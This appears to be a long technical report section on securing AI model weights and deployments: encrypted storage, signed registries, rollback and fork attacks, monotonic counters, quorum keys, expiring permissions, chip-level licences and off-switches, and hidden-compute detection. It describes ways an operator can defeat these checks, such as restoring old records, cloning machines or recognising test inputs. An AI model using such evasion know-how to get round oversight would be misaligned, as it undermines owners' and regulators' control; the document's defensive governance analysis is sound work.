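Authenticated encryption such as AES-GCM uses a tag to detect changes to a block, but it can miss a swap of two unaltered blocks. If the loader reads each block's initialization vector from the disk, the operator can exchange blocks 10 and 20 together with their vectors and tags. Both blocks decrypt correctly, and the model runs with some of its weights in the wrong places.

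Deriving each vector from the block's position, as Sommer and colleagues do, ties the block to its place but doesn't stop the operator from replacing the entire model. The operator can copy version 6's blocks, tags and wrapped key over those of version 7, and the older model will decrypt because all of its parts are genuine. To detect the replacement, the loader has to compare the root of the tree with the root that the owner recorded for version 7.

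Sommer and colleagues built CVM-Store, a storage system that combines encryption with a hash tree, and name model weights as one of its uses. The system treats each file as write-once, so it builds the tree only once, and it uses the encryption tags as leaves instead of hashing the blocks separately. With all protections on, one core read large files at up to 13.3 GiB per second, and speeds were 1 to 19 per cent below the drive's limit. At the top speed, reading a 400 GB model takes about 28 seconds. Linux's standard hash-tree tool for read-only disks, dm-verity, reached 2.53 GB per second in a confidential virtual machine, or about 158 seconds for the same model.

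Only someone with the data key can compute the tags used as leaves, so an owner who wants outsiders to check the files without being able to read them needs ordinary hashes as well. The host can still see file sizes and which parts of a file the loader reads, but if the loader reads a model from end to end, this reveals little more than the model's size.

### What a model signature proves

The owner can make the root trustworthy by signing it, for instance by including it in the file list that the OpenSSF format signs.

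NVIDIA has used the format to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It puts the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. A user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs an open-source tool to verify the signature. Publishers who don't have a certificate from a recognised authority can sign with one they issue themselves or use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage a long-term signing key.

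On a rented server, an operator who runs this check outside the TEE can replace the certificate or the tool, or simply claim that the check succeeded. The owner should therefore build both the tool and the certificate into the measured loader. NVIDIA also recommends verifying the tool's hash before installation.

A valid signature shows that these files were signed with a particular private key, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. NVIDIA signs models after training and packaging, just before publication, so the signature would also cover any hidden behaviour trained into the model. The signature also doesn't show that the model is still current or that the right person used the key, which depends on how the owner decides who may sign.

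### Hashes that identify the wrong weights

A hash is useful only if everyone agrees on what goes into it. A model file contains tensors, which are arrays of numbers, each with a name, a shape and a number format. Hashing the file as it sits on the disk is unambiguous. Some tools instead hash the tensors after loading them, and then somebody has to specify the order. If one program goes through them alphabetically and another layer by layer, they compute

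H(A ‖ B) and H(B ‖ A),

which differ although the weights are identical. This mistake causes false alarms, and staff who see enough of them may turn the check off.

A hash of only a model's weight values can miss some alterations. Suppose layers 12 and 13 each contain a matrix of the same shape, and an attacker swaps the two matrices' names in the file. A tool that hashes the values in file order gets the same result as before, but the model now uses each matrix in the wrong layer. The hash also doesn't record where one tensor ends and the next begins, so the arrays [1, 2] and [3] produce the same hash as [1] and [2, 3]. To prevent both problems, the tool should sort the tensors by name and hash each one's name, shape, number format and length along with its values.

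Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. If the loader hashes the 400 GB file and another program then quantizes it to 100 GB, at 4 bits per weight, the hash doesn't match the weights that run, and whoever controls that program can change the model after the check. Even if nobody tampers with the model, the quantized weights have a new hash that can't be derived from the old one, so an outsider can't tell from the new hash that the weights came from version 7.

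Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, link the two hashes. They designed their protocol to prove that a model has gone through a particular safety test, but its preparation step works for any quantized model:

1. The owner checks a TEE's attestation and sends it the full model in encrypted form.
2. The TEE decrypts the model, quantizes it and hashes both versions.
3. The TEE returns the quantized model to the owner in encrypted form and publishes an attestation in a public log that links the two hashes.

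Anyone who trusts the TEE and its quantization program can then accept that the second hash belongs to a quantized version of the first model. A TEE also runs the safety test on the quantized model and attests to the score. When users send prompts, the serving TEE compares the model's hash with the published attestations and stops if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the output and the score.

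Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could deploy the full model and present the quantized model's score as a valid approximation. This calls for caution, because the attestation proves where the quantized weights came from, but not that they behave like the originals. In their tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4 per cent in the TEE, while a 16-bit version scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in.

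The prototype ran on a processor without a GPU and generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At the prices paid, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. This makes it too slow and expensive for serving a large model, but preparation happens only once per version. For the example server, the owner can have the model quantized this way, put both hashes in the registry entry, and make the loader check the 100 GB it sends to the GPUs. This check can't catch bits that flip in memory afterwards.

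### A withdrawn model returns from a backup

Suppose the owner signs the whole registry each time it changes and numbers the signed records:

| Date | Record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41 | Version 6 approved; "champion" points to version 6 |
| 10 March | 42 | Version 7 approved; "champion" points to version 7 |
| 12 March | 43 | Version 6 withdrawn because of a flaw |

On 20 March a drive fails, and the operator restores the backup from 5 March. The disk now holds record 41, the weights of version 6, their hash tree, the signatures and the wrapped key. The server restarts, looks up "champion" and loads the flawed model.

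| Check | Result after the restore |
|---|---|
| Each block against the hash tree | Passes, because the blocks are genuine |
| The root against the signed file list | Passes, because both belong to version 6 |
| The owner's signatures | Pass, because withdrawing a version doesn't cancel its signature |
| Version 6's status | Passes, because record 41 lists it as approved |
| Attestation of the loader | Passes, because the loader hasn't changed |
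| The record number against a number kept off the disk | Fails, because 41 is lower than 43 |

This operator made a mistake, but a dishonest operator could crash the server and restore the same backup on purpose. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes online from offline rollback. In an online attack, the operator replaces data while the program is running, and the program can check the data against hashes in its protected memory. An offline attack begins with a crash, which clears that memory. When the program restarts, it can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary failure.

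The key service could prevent this case by refusing to unwrap version 6's key after the withdrawal, but that wouldn't help with the rest of record 41. If the owner had since removed a leaky program from the list of programs allowed to run a model, restoring the old record would put it back on the list.

### Counters that can only rise

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but never down. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how systems such as Memoir, ROTE and Nimble use one to enforce state continuity, which means that a program always resumes from its latest state. Each time the data change, the program combines the hashes of all its files into one digest D, adds the counter value n and signs the result:

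seal = Sign(H(D ‖ n)).

When the program next reads the data, it verifies the signature, compares n with the current counter, and checks the files against D. The seal on the March backup contains 41, but the counter is at 43, so the program stops.

Confidential virtual machines have no such counter. Early versions of SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, had one, but Sommer and colleagues report that updates took 60 to 250 milliseconds and that the counters could wear out within days. A registry that changes a few times a month would never wear one out, but an owner using confidential virtual machines still needs a counter from another source. Memoir uses a TPM, a small security chip found in most servers. Here, the TPM is inside the operator's server, so an owner who distrusts the operator is better off keeping the counter elsewhere.

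In the example, the key service is a suitable place because it runs on the owner's premises and the loader has to contact it before every load. The service can store the number 43 and the digest of record 43, and send both with the data key. The loader then rejects any other record. Similarly, in CVM-Store, the encrypted message that delivers the disk key also contains the details the virtual machine needs to reach its counter service. The owner must never restore the key service from an old backup, because that would also restore an older number.

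A program that updates its own records has to write each new record and raise the counter, and the machine may crash between the two steps. If the program raises the counter first, a crash can leave record 42 on disk and the counter at 43, so the loader rejects a disk that nobody has tampered with. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) therefore writes the record first, with its number inside. After a crash, the disk can be at most one record ahead of the counter, and the program raises the counter when it restarts.

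A dishonest operator could use the same gap to erase a withdrawal by crashing the machine before the counter rises. The owner should therefore count a withdrawal as complete only once the counter service has confirmed it. CVM-Store can confirm changes in batches, which is faster but puts all the unconfirmed ones at risk. With a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds to the counter service, confirming every operation slowed three storage-heavy tests by 7.3 to 9.7 per cent. This slowdown is negligible for a registry, so there is no reason to batch changes.

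### Counters on several machines

If a single counter service fails, no server can start. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) spreads the job over several SGX processors, which together detect rollback. An attacker can defeat the system only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. It was also much faster than the counters built into a single machine. But an operator who owns all the machines may be able to reset them all, so a model owner who adopts the scheme should place some of them with another company.

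Nimble uses a log that programs can add to but not rewrite. Ordinary cloud storage keeps the log, and small programs called endorsers run in TEEs and remember only its latest entry. For the registry, the exchange would run as follows:

1. To record a change, the registry program signs the new digest together with its position in the log, say 43, and asks the service to add it at that position.
2. To read the registry after a restart, the program sends the service a fresh random number.
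3. A majority of the endorsers sign the latest entry and the random number.
4. The program checks these signatures, confirms that the entry is at position 43 and that its own signature covers the same position, and compares the digest with the registry on the disk.

The random number rules out replayed answers, and the endorsers have no command for going back to an earlier entry. They lose their memory when they crash, so Nimble needs several of them and a procedure for replacing them. Angel and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the core protocol, including the replacement procedure, never returns an old entry as the latest.

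Nimble handled about 50,000 requests per second on in-memory storage, with delays of around 3 milliseconds. A write took about 30 milliseconds on Azure's table storage with copies in several regions. The proof assumes that the TEEs are not compromised, and the design does not cover physical attacks.

### Clones and forks

A counter check at start-up doesn't cover a server that never restarts. Suppose the operator starts the same confidential virtual machine on two servers while record 42 is current, and both load version 6. The owner then withdraws version 6 in record 43, which the operator delivers to the first server but withholds from the second. The first server stops using version 6, but the second keeps serving it. This is a fork, in which two copies continue from the same point with different histories and neither detects a problem. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution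 Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) pointed out that SGX lacked system support against both rollback and forking.

CVM-Store treats every start as a new virtual machine that the owner has to approve, and its counter service rejects updates from clones. But a clone that only serves a model may never send an update, so the loader must also request the current record number regularly, perhaps every hour, and stop the model if it receives no valid response. The key service can then no longer stay offline between loads, although a separate service that stores the record number but no keys could handle these requests instead.

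Keyfort tackles old software, old data and clones together. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, built it for chips based on RISC-V, an open processor design. It extends the security monitor, the trusted firmware that starts and stops TEEs on these chips:

- The monitor records the latest version of each program and refuses to start an older one. A newer version has to go through a special update procedure.
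- It counts the running copies of each program and refuses to exceed a limit, which is one unless the program's certificate sets a higher number.
- It provides monotonic counters. These belong to the program as a whole, not to one version, so they survive updates.

During an update or a move to another device, the monitor pauses the old copy before it activates the new one, and destroys the old copy before the new one accepts any input, so the two never work at the same time.

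On the example server, the version check would apply to the loader, and a counter would protect the registry. Without the counter, an up-to-date loader would still accept record 41.

Wilde and colleagues measured the slowdown and downtime on a small RISC-V board with a 1.5 GHz processor. Adding a counter made saving and reading 16 bytes of data 0.88 to 1.63 per cent slower, and for 1 MB the difference was below 0.01 per cent. An update interrupted service for less than 10 milliseconds when the program had up to 16 KB of data to carry over, and for 2.9 seconds with 1 MB. Moving the program to another board interrupted service for under 0.7 seconds with up to 16 KB and 3.7 seconds with 1 MB. A registry of a few kilobytes is small enough for the shorter interruptions. The weights are not, but they don't need this procedure because the signed root already protects them.

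These figures come from a board for small connected devices, and nobody has built Keyfort for the AMD and Intel processors in AI servers. Keyfort also depends on memory that the operator can't restore to an earlier state. Many phones and vehicles have such memory in their flash storage. Without it, the operator could roll back the monitor's own records during a restart.

| System | Where it keeps the latest number | What the operator has to defeat |
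|---|---|---|
| Memoir | A TPM in the server | The TPM |
| ROTE | Several SGX processors | All of them, by resetting each to its initial state |
| Nimble | The protected memory of several endorsers | The TEEs of a majority of endorsers |
| CVM-Store | An external counter service | The counter service |
| Keyfort | Replay-protected flash memory | The flash memory's protection or the security monitor |

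Keeping the number in the key service is simplest for the example owner. Nimble or ROTE makes more sense for a company with many servers, where one unavailable machine would stop all of them from restarting.

### Restoring an older version on purpose

Version 7 may work worse than version 5, so the owner may want to restore version 5. A counter that only rises still allows this, because the owner can sign record 44, which makes version 5 current again. But if the owner's staff look up the candidate versions in an old record from the operator's disk, the operator can give them record 41, which has a genuine signature. That record lists version 6 as approved, so they may pick it. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack.

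In Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, the latest seal covers the program's history and the rules on which versions are still eligible. In the example registry, each new record would list every version with its root and current status, so record 44 would still show version 6 as withdrawn. Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, where it added less than a second to simple builds and under 5 per cent to the build time of long ones.

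Some registries make a withdrawal easy to reverse. In SecAI-Hub's *ai-model-registry*, a small open-source program, a "revoked" model can't run, but anyone with the service's access token can promote it to "trusted" again. The program checks the file's hash during promotion, and version 6 would pass because nobody has altered it. Only the "deleted" state blocks promotion. To make a withdrawal final, an owner can use a state that nobody can reverse, or destroy every copy of the keys that can decrypt that version.

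Detecting a rollback keeps the wrong model from running, but it can also leave the server with no model to run. Rollbaccine, a system by Chu and colleagues, therefore also helps programs recover, by copying disk writes to other machines and restoring the missing data after an attack. It added at most 19 per cent overhead in most tests, but reduced throughput by 71 per cent in a mail-server test. The example server doesn't need continuous copying, because the weights of a finished version never change and the registry is tiny. The owner can keep one copy of both elsewhere and resend whatever is missing. Resending all 400 GB over a 10-gigabit connection would take about five and a half minutes.

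## Deciding who can add, run and withdraw models

If a thief signs a version 8 with the owner's key, the example server loads it just as it would a genuine release. Each party's keys therefore determine what it can do alone.

### Five powers over one model

| Power | What somebody needs to use it |
|---|---|
| Add a model or version | The key that signs registry records |
| Approve a program to run it | Control of the list of measurements in the key service |
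| Release the weights | The decryption key |
| Withdraw a version | The registry key, or the ability to refuse the decryption key |
| Change the rules | Control of the list of signers and of the key service's policy |

Whoever can change the rules effectively has the other four powers too, because that person can add a signer or approve a new program. Anyone who controls the electricity can switch the machine off without a key.

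The server needs only public keys to check signatures, so the owner should keep the signing keys elsewhere. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a review of attacks on models in phones and other local devices, recommends giving each device its own credentials and not letting any device sign releases for the whole fleet. An attacker who breaks into one device then gets no credentials or keys that work on the others.

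### The owner, the operator, a quorum or a regulator

In the simplest arrangement, which companies already sell, the model owner holds every key. Fortanix, a security company, describes a key manager that releases the keys automatically once the hardware and software pass attestation, with "no operator override possible". The customer runs the model but never holds the keys or sees the weights.

The operator can still shut the machine down, refuse an update or delete the encrypted files. The owner can withdraw version 7 overnight or replace it with a worse model, and a hospital that depends on the model has no say in either decision.

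Under joint control, the measured loader accepts a new registry record only if both the owner and the hospital have signed it, so neither can change the model alone. However, either can block a change, including an urgent fix, and if either loses its key, no further changes can be made.

A quorum can approve a change even if some signers don't sign. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a procedure for approving firmware updates that would also work for registry records. The device hashes the update and checks each signature against a list of n authorised signers. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the update once k different authorised signers have approved it.

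| Arrangement | Signatures needed (k of n) | Keys a thief must steal (k) | Lost keys it survives (n − k) | Refusals that block a change (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Owner and operator | 2 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Quorum | 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. An owner could require three signatures to add a model but only one to withdraw it, so that any signer who notices a flaw can act immediately. But anyone who stole one key could then take the hospital's model offline. Changes to the list of signers need the highest threshold, because otherwise any three of the five could permanently remove the other two.

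Counting signatures does not help if one administrator still holds the decryption key. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method from 1979, divides that key as well. For a three-of-five quorum, a program treats the key K as a number, picks random numbers a and b, and computes

f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p),

where p is a large prime. The five holders receive f(1) to f(5). Any three of these values determine the curve and therefore K = f(0), while two reveal nothing about it. The program has to generate K and combine the shares inside a TEE, because anyone who saw the whole key could keep it. The quorum then controls each load of the model, but not each answer the model gives.

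A regulator can be one of the signers or issue a separate licence. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signed licence that names a model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. A regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives could hold the signing key. The budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations, tokens, running time or uses of a tool. Hardware cannot detect whether a model has harmed anyone, so people judge that separately and then decide whether to renew the licence.

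A regulator that only countersigns can block any model, but it cannot start one or read its weights. If it could also approve programs by itself, it could approve one that copies the weights out.

### Withdrawing a model that is already running

Withholding the decryption key does not stop a server that has already loaded the weights, and the operator can block a stop command before it reaches the server. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

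Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working demonstration that uses Intel SGX as the TEE. Mithril Security makes software for TEEs, and the Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on extinction risks from AI. In the scenario, a "custodian" lends a model to a borrower, who runs it on its own premises but must not get the weights.

1. The custodian supplies the protected server program, without the model, and sets the number of queries that the borrower's users may make.
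2. The borrower starts the program, and the custodian sends it the model once attestation succeeds.
3. Before each answer, the program asks the custodian's server whether the user has any queries left.
4. When the budget runs out, the custodian decides whether to extend it.
5. If the custodian shuts its server down, the program receives no approvals and stops answering.

The borrower gains nothing by blocking the connection to the custodian, because the model also stops when it receives no messages. But a fault at the custodian's end stops the model too, and the custodian learns how much the borrower uses the model.

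The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small image-recognition model, on an Intel processor without a GPU. The Future of Life Institute says the system may not be ready to deploy, because of its speed and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. The institute imagines the United States using such a system to lease advanced models to allied countries while keeping each ally's data confidential.

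Asking the owner for permission before every query allows the fastest withdrawal but leaves the service most vulnerable to outages at the owner's end. Longer permissions make the service more resilient but delay withdrawal. Suppose the example owner issues permissions that last 24 hours and renews them every hour. A withdrawal then takes effect within 24 hours, and the hospital can keep working through an outage of at least 23 hours. The loader needs a clock that the operator cannot set back. It could count the chip's working cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could then leave a chip idle and save up permission for later.

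Revocation can cut off future keys and updates, but it cannot recall weights that have already been extracted (*Toward Secure AI at the Edge*). An owner with many borrowers can still trace a leak to a particular device by putting a different fingerprint in each copy of the weights. A watermark shared by all the copies identifies only the owner.

### Weights withheld from their developer

A model's developer normally has a plaintext copy of the weights, and controlling the keys on someone else's server cannot stop the developer from using that copy. Model locking is a proposal to prevent that copy from existing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights during training. The developer can train and test the model on those chips, but needs a decryption key from an outside body, such as a regulator or a group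 of safety evaluators, to deploy it elsewhere. Several parties might have to agree before anyone receives the key.

Encryption has to start with the first training step, because a plaintext copy of the weights from halfway through training would already be valuable. RAND's SL4 condition that the key exist only inside the TEE similarly keeps the weights from the owner's staff, but its purpose is to prevent theft.

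Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. Because it controls release, it is much more useful against theft or hasty publication of the model. They cite an estimate that model locking needs one to five years of research before it is ready.

### A second virtual machine

An attestation report describes only one virtual machine, not everything the operator is running. Gloria Z, writing as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine. This second machine could run a different model or skip all monitoring, and neither machine can observe the other.

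This does little harm to the owner of version 7, because the second machine never receives the key to that version's weights. It matters far more to a regulator, or to a hospital board that wants only registered models to run in its building, because they need to know about every accelerator, including those nobody has sent a report for.

Gloria Z estimates how much an operator could hide in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1 per cent of the capacity escapes notice, the hidden part performs

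100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

A treaty proposed by MIRI has a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Reaching it would take

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The post's figure of "about 100 days" is close enough for a rough estimate, but it assumes that the hidden GPUs run at full speed without a break. Training usually runs much slower, and at 40 per cent of full speed the operator would need about 289 days. Running an existing model in secret takes much less hardware than training one. A hundred GPUs can hold 12 copies of the example model, at eight GPUs each.

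Inspectors could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic. They could also repeat randomly chosen declared jobs, or send a GPU a problem that it can solve in time only if it holds the weights it is supposed to hold. Gloria Z expects that an operator would find it harder to make false accounts match all of these signals at once. A discrepancy of 1 per cent may still be hard to tell from normal variation.

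Even when a registered model is running on an attested server, a different model may be answering requests. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* suggests occasionally sending test inputs with known correct outputs and flagging devices that get them wrong. This works only while the operator can't recognise the test inputs, because an operator who can may send them to the registered model and all other requests to a different one.

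*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few data centres from training onwards, because monitoring has to cover every running copy. Another party would have to be able to verify that those sites are secure, including against insiders. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

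### A monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure

A TEE makes it harder to falsify records of what a machine has done, but Petrie and Aarne stress that it does not stop anyone from running other software. Preventing this would require the accelerator itself to apply the rules to every program. Their proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), has two parts.

The guarantee processor is a small, separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world. In the strictest version, all data and instructions pass through it. It can sign statements about the chip's work, such as "this model was trained with less than X operations", without revealing the details, and it can refuse work that breaks its rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states can set those rules. An owner can also make a binding commitment by accepting a set of rules for a fixed period, with no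 way to cancel it.

The secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If its sensors detect tampering, the enclosure wipes the secret keys. It can also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it or by burning a layer of reactive material on the chip's surface.

With these parts in place, weights could be decryptable only on named devices. Petrie and Aarne describe the exchange as follows:

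1. The operator declares which devices will communicate with each other.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its permitted partners, either from an outside authority that approves the group or from a table stored on the device.
3. It generates a random session key and encrypts that key separately for each partner.
4. It encrypts everything it sends with the session key, so a device outside the group receives only ciphertext.

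By their estimate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of its computing power.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a simpler version for devices with an ordinary TEE, in which the vendor's licence token carries the decryption key in a form that only one device can read. This binds the weights to that device but does not stop it from running other models.

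A flexHEG data centre could also show that it had no capacity left for a secret training run, if signed records of all its work add up to everything its chips could have done. But Petrie and colleagues note that the processor cannot determine who benefits from a computation or what happens to its output. A developer could also disguise a large system as several small models that pass text to one another.

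Timing is another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that if chip makers built it into their designs, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI work. Even if the work had begun when they published in April 2025, the new chips would not displace the old ones until the end of 2028 at the earliest.

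They therefore favour replacing the network card, which connects a server to other servers. Outside companies could make the new card and fit it to existing machines. The card would not have access to the NVLink traffic among the eight GPUs of the example server, so it would have to read the GPUs' memory directly. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked outside devices from reading that memory, so monitoring the chip and hiding the weights would have to be designed together.

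*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a narrower, purpose-built module that holds the weights and has a minimal interface. It would replace the dozens of components that advanced TEE systems depend on. A single simple device would be easier to defend, though the agenda does not call it a complete solution.

### Licences and off-switches on the chip

A chip can also require a licence for its computing power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a licence that grants a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out. The meter might count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles.

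The provider signs each licence to prevent forgery, and the chip checks the signature with its stored copy of the provider's public key. Each licence also contains a device number, so it can't be used on another chip, and a serial number that rises with each new licence, which lets the chip reject old ones. The operator can deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.

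A single check is a single target for an attacker. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling some essential function, such as an adder or a switch that directs data. Each block works independently:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the operator sends to the licensing authority.
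3. The authority returns a licence signed for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
4. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

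The scheme then depends on keeping the authority's keys safe. Anyone who steals them can license any chip, and anyone who destroys every copy can permanently stop all the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several places, a quorum of signers, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days in case the network fails. Because the allowance starts at zero, even a brief power cut would stop a chip until a new licence arrived.

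These licences limit how much a chip computes, whichever model it runs. To enforce a licence for version 7 alone, the chip would also have to check the hash of the weights it loads, which something like the guarantee processor could do. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign particular models, together with their safeguards, as always allowed. They add that this is risky because nobody could revoke the approval if a model's dangers emerged only later.

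The company Taalas goes furthest in tying a chip to a model. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), it burns one model's weights permanently into each chip and reaches about 17,000 tokens per second per user. The owner can't switch such a chip to an unregistered model, but also has to replace the chip to update the model.

### What exists and what is a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms. It found that guarantee processors, embedded off-switches and licences enforced by hardware still required research and development. It rated requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically as "speculative", with no prototype.

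| Mechanism | State |
|---|---|
| Decryption keys released only to attested, approved programs | On sale |
| Lending a model with a query budget and an off-switch | Demonstrated with a small model on a processor |
| Licences that unlock functions of a chip | Sold by Intel for some server processors as a paid upgrade, not as a limit on AI |
| One model burned into each chip | Produced by Taalas |
| Licence tokens that tie weights to one device's TEE | Proposed, using parts that exist |
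| Model locking during training | Design |
| Guarantee processor and secure enclosure | Design, with an early prototype that measures power use |
| Thousands of off-switches in each chip | Circuit design |

An owner who only wants to protect weights does not have to wait for the designs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can protect them and gives the example of DistilLock, which runs a company's model in a TEE on the customer's device. The customer can use the model's answers to train a smaller model without seeing the original weights. The owner then has to decide whether the customer may add the smaller model to the registry, and who may withdraw it.

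### The chip maker's keys and the power to refuse

Every key arrangement described here depends on the manufacturer's own keys, which can also sign reports for machines with no protection. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEEs to accept. A government might order its own chip makers to sign such reports.

A forged processor report would be enough to steal the weights from the example server, even though AMD or Intel signs that report and NVIDIA signs those of the GPUs. The thief could run a fake virtual machine, attach genuine GPUs, pass on their genuine reports and read the weights as the loader decrypted them. Independent keys help only if a thief needs all of them. An owner could also require a signature from a security chip that an inspector has fitted to the server. Gloria Z also mentions deriving a chip's identity from tiny physical differences between chips, so that no manufacturer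 has to generate and install the key.

Closed designs make the problem worse, because outsiders can't check whether a chip does what its maker promises. Open designs for the root of trust exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and Gloria Z reports that open designs have already gone into commercial products such as Chromebooks. However, a published design doesn't prove that the factory built it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two of them agree, which would make a hidden flaw in one processor much less useful. But most of the accelerator would still be proprietary.

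Better hardware can't settle the objection that somebody will use these controls against the people who depend on them. Ansari writes that remote disablement creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. O'Gara and colleagues warn of surveillance and of interference with legitimate business. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse", and offer three safeguards:

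- Several major states would have to approve each rule.
- The chips could report on their work without being able to block it, which gives governments no new means of coercion.
- A permanent baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights, could guarantee certain uses even after a licence expires, such as work on small clusters.

The baseline is the weakest of these. If it can't be changed, nobody can reliably fix its flaws, but if it can, the authority may remove it. The original plan for flexHEG included rules that would limit all future rules, but Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Chips that can only report are easier to defend politically, but they don't stop a government that is willing to be caught.

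A hospital that borrows a model faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the owner can switch the model off in a dispute over fees, or go bankrupt and close. Before relying on the model, the hospital can negotiate permissions that last longer than a likely outage, and have an escrow agent hold a key that can renew them if the owner no longer exists.

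## Loading and serving models from protected memory

Once the loader has the key and has checked the registry, it copies the weights to the GPUs through encrypted staging buffers, which is several times slower than an ordinary copy. Commands to the GPU also take longer. While the model runs, protection can reduce a server's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending mostly on the software.

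### Moving 400 GB onto eight GPUs

Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a rate of about 10 GB per second into one B200. NVIDIA's software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single processor core, so extra threads don't help, and with 16 threads the rate fell to 5.4 GB per second. But each GPU has its own encrypted session, so a loader can fill several at once:

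One session: 400 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 40 seconds

Eight sessions, 50 GB each: 50 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 5 seconds

Without protection, each GPU's share would take about one second. The 5-second figure assumes that all eight sessions run at full speed together. Another test in the same benchmark gives only 3.5 GB per second, which would mean about 14 seconds.

Engineers normally speed up such copies with "pinned" memory, which the system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. But Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that pinned memory was slower than ordinary memory in confidential mode on a B300, reaching 4 to 11 GB per second compared with 15.

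The calculation excludes the time needed to start the virtual machine, perform attestation, read the disk, and decrypt and hash the stored files. Even at CVM-Store's top speed, reading, decrypting and checking the files would take about 28 seconds, longer than copying them to eight GPUs in parallel.

Slow decryption software can add far more time. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format for encrypted models. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the first read of an array of about 156 million weights (311 MB at 16 bits each) took 0.458 seconds from an encrypted file, compared with 0.043 seconds from an unencrypted one. At that rate, decrypting 400 GB one array after another would add about nine minutes.

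Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed complete loads of GPT-OSS-120B, a 63 GB model, onto one B300:

| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| Default loader | 287 s |
| Default loader with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s |
| Eight GPU contexts that stay open between loads | 20 s |
| Eight contexts, opened before the load begins | 8.4 s |

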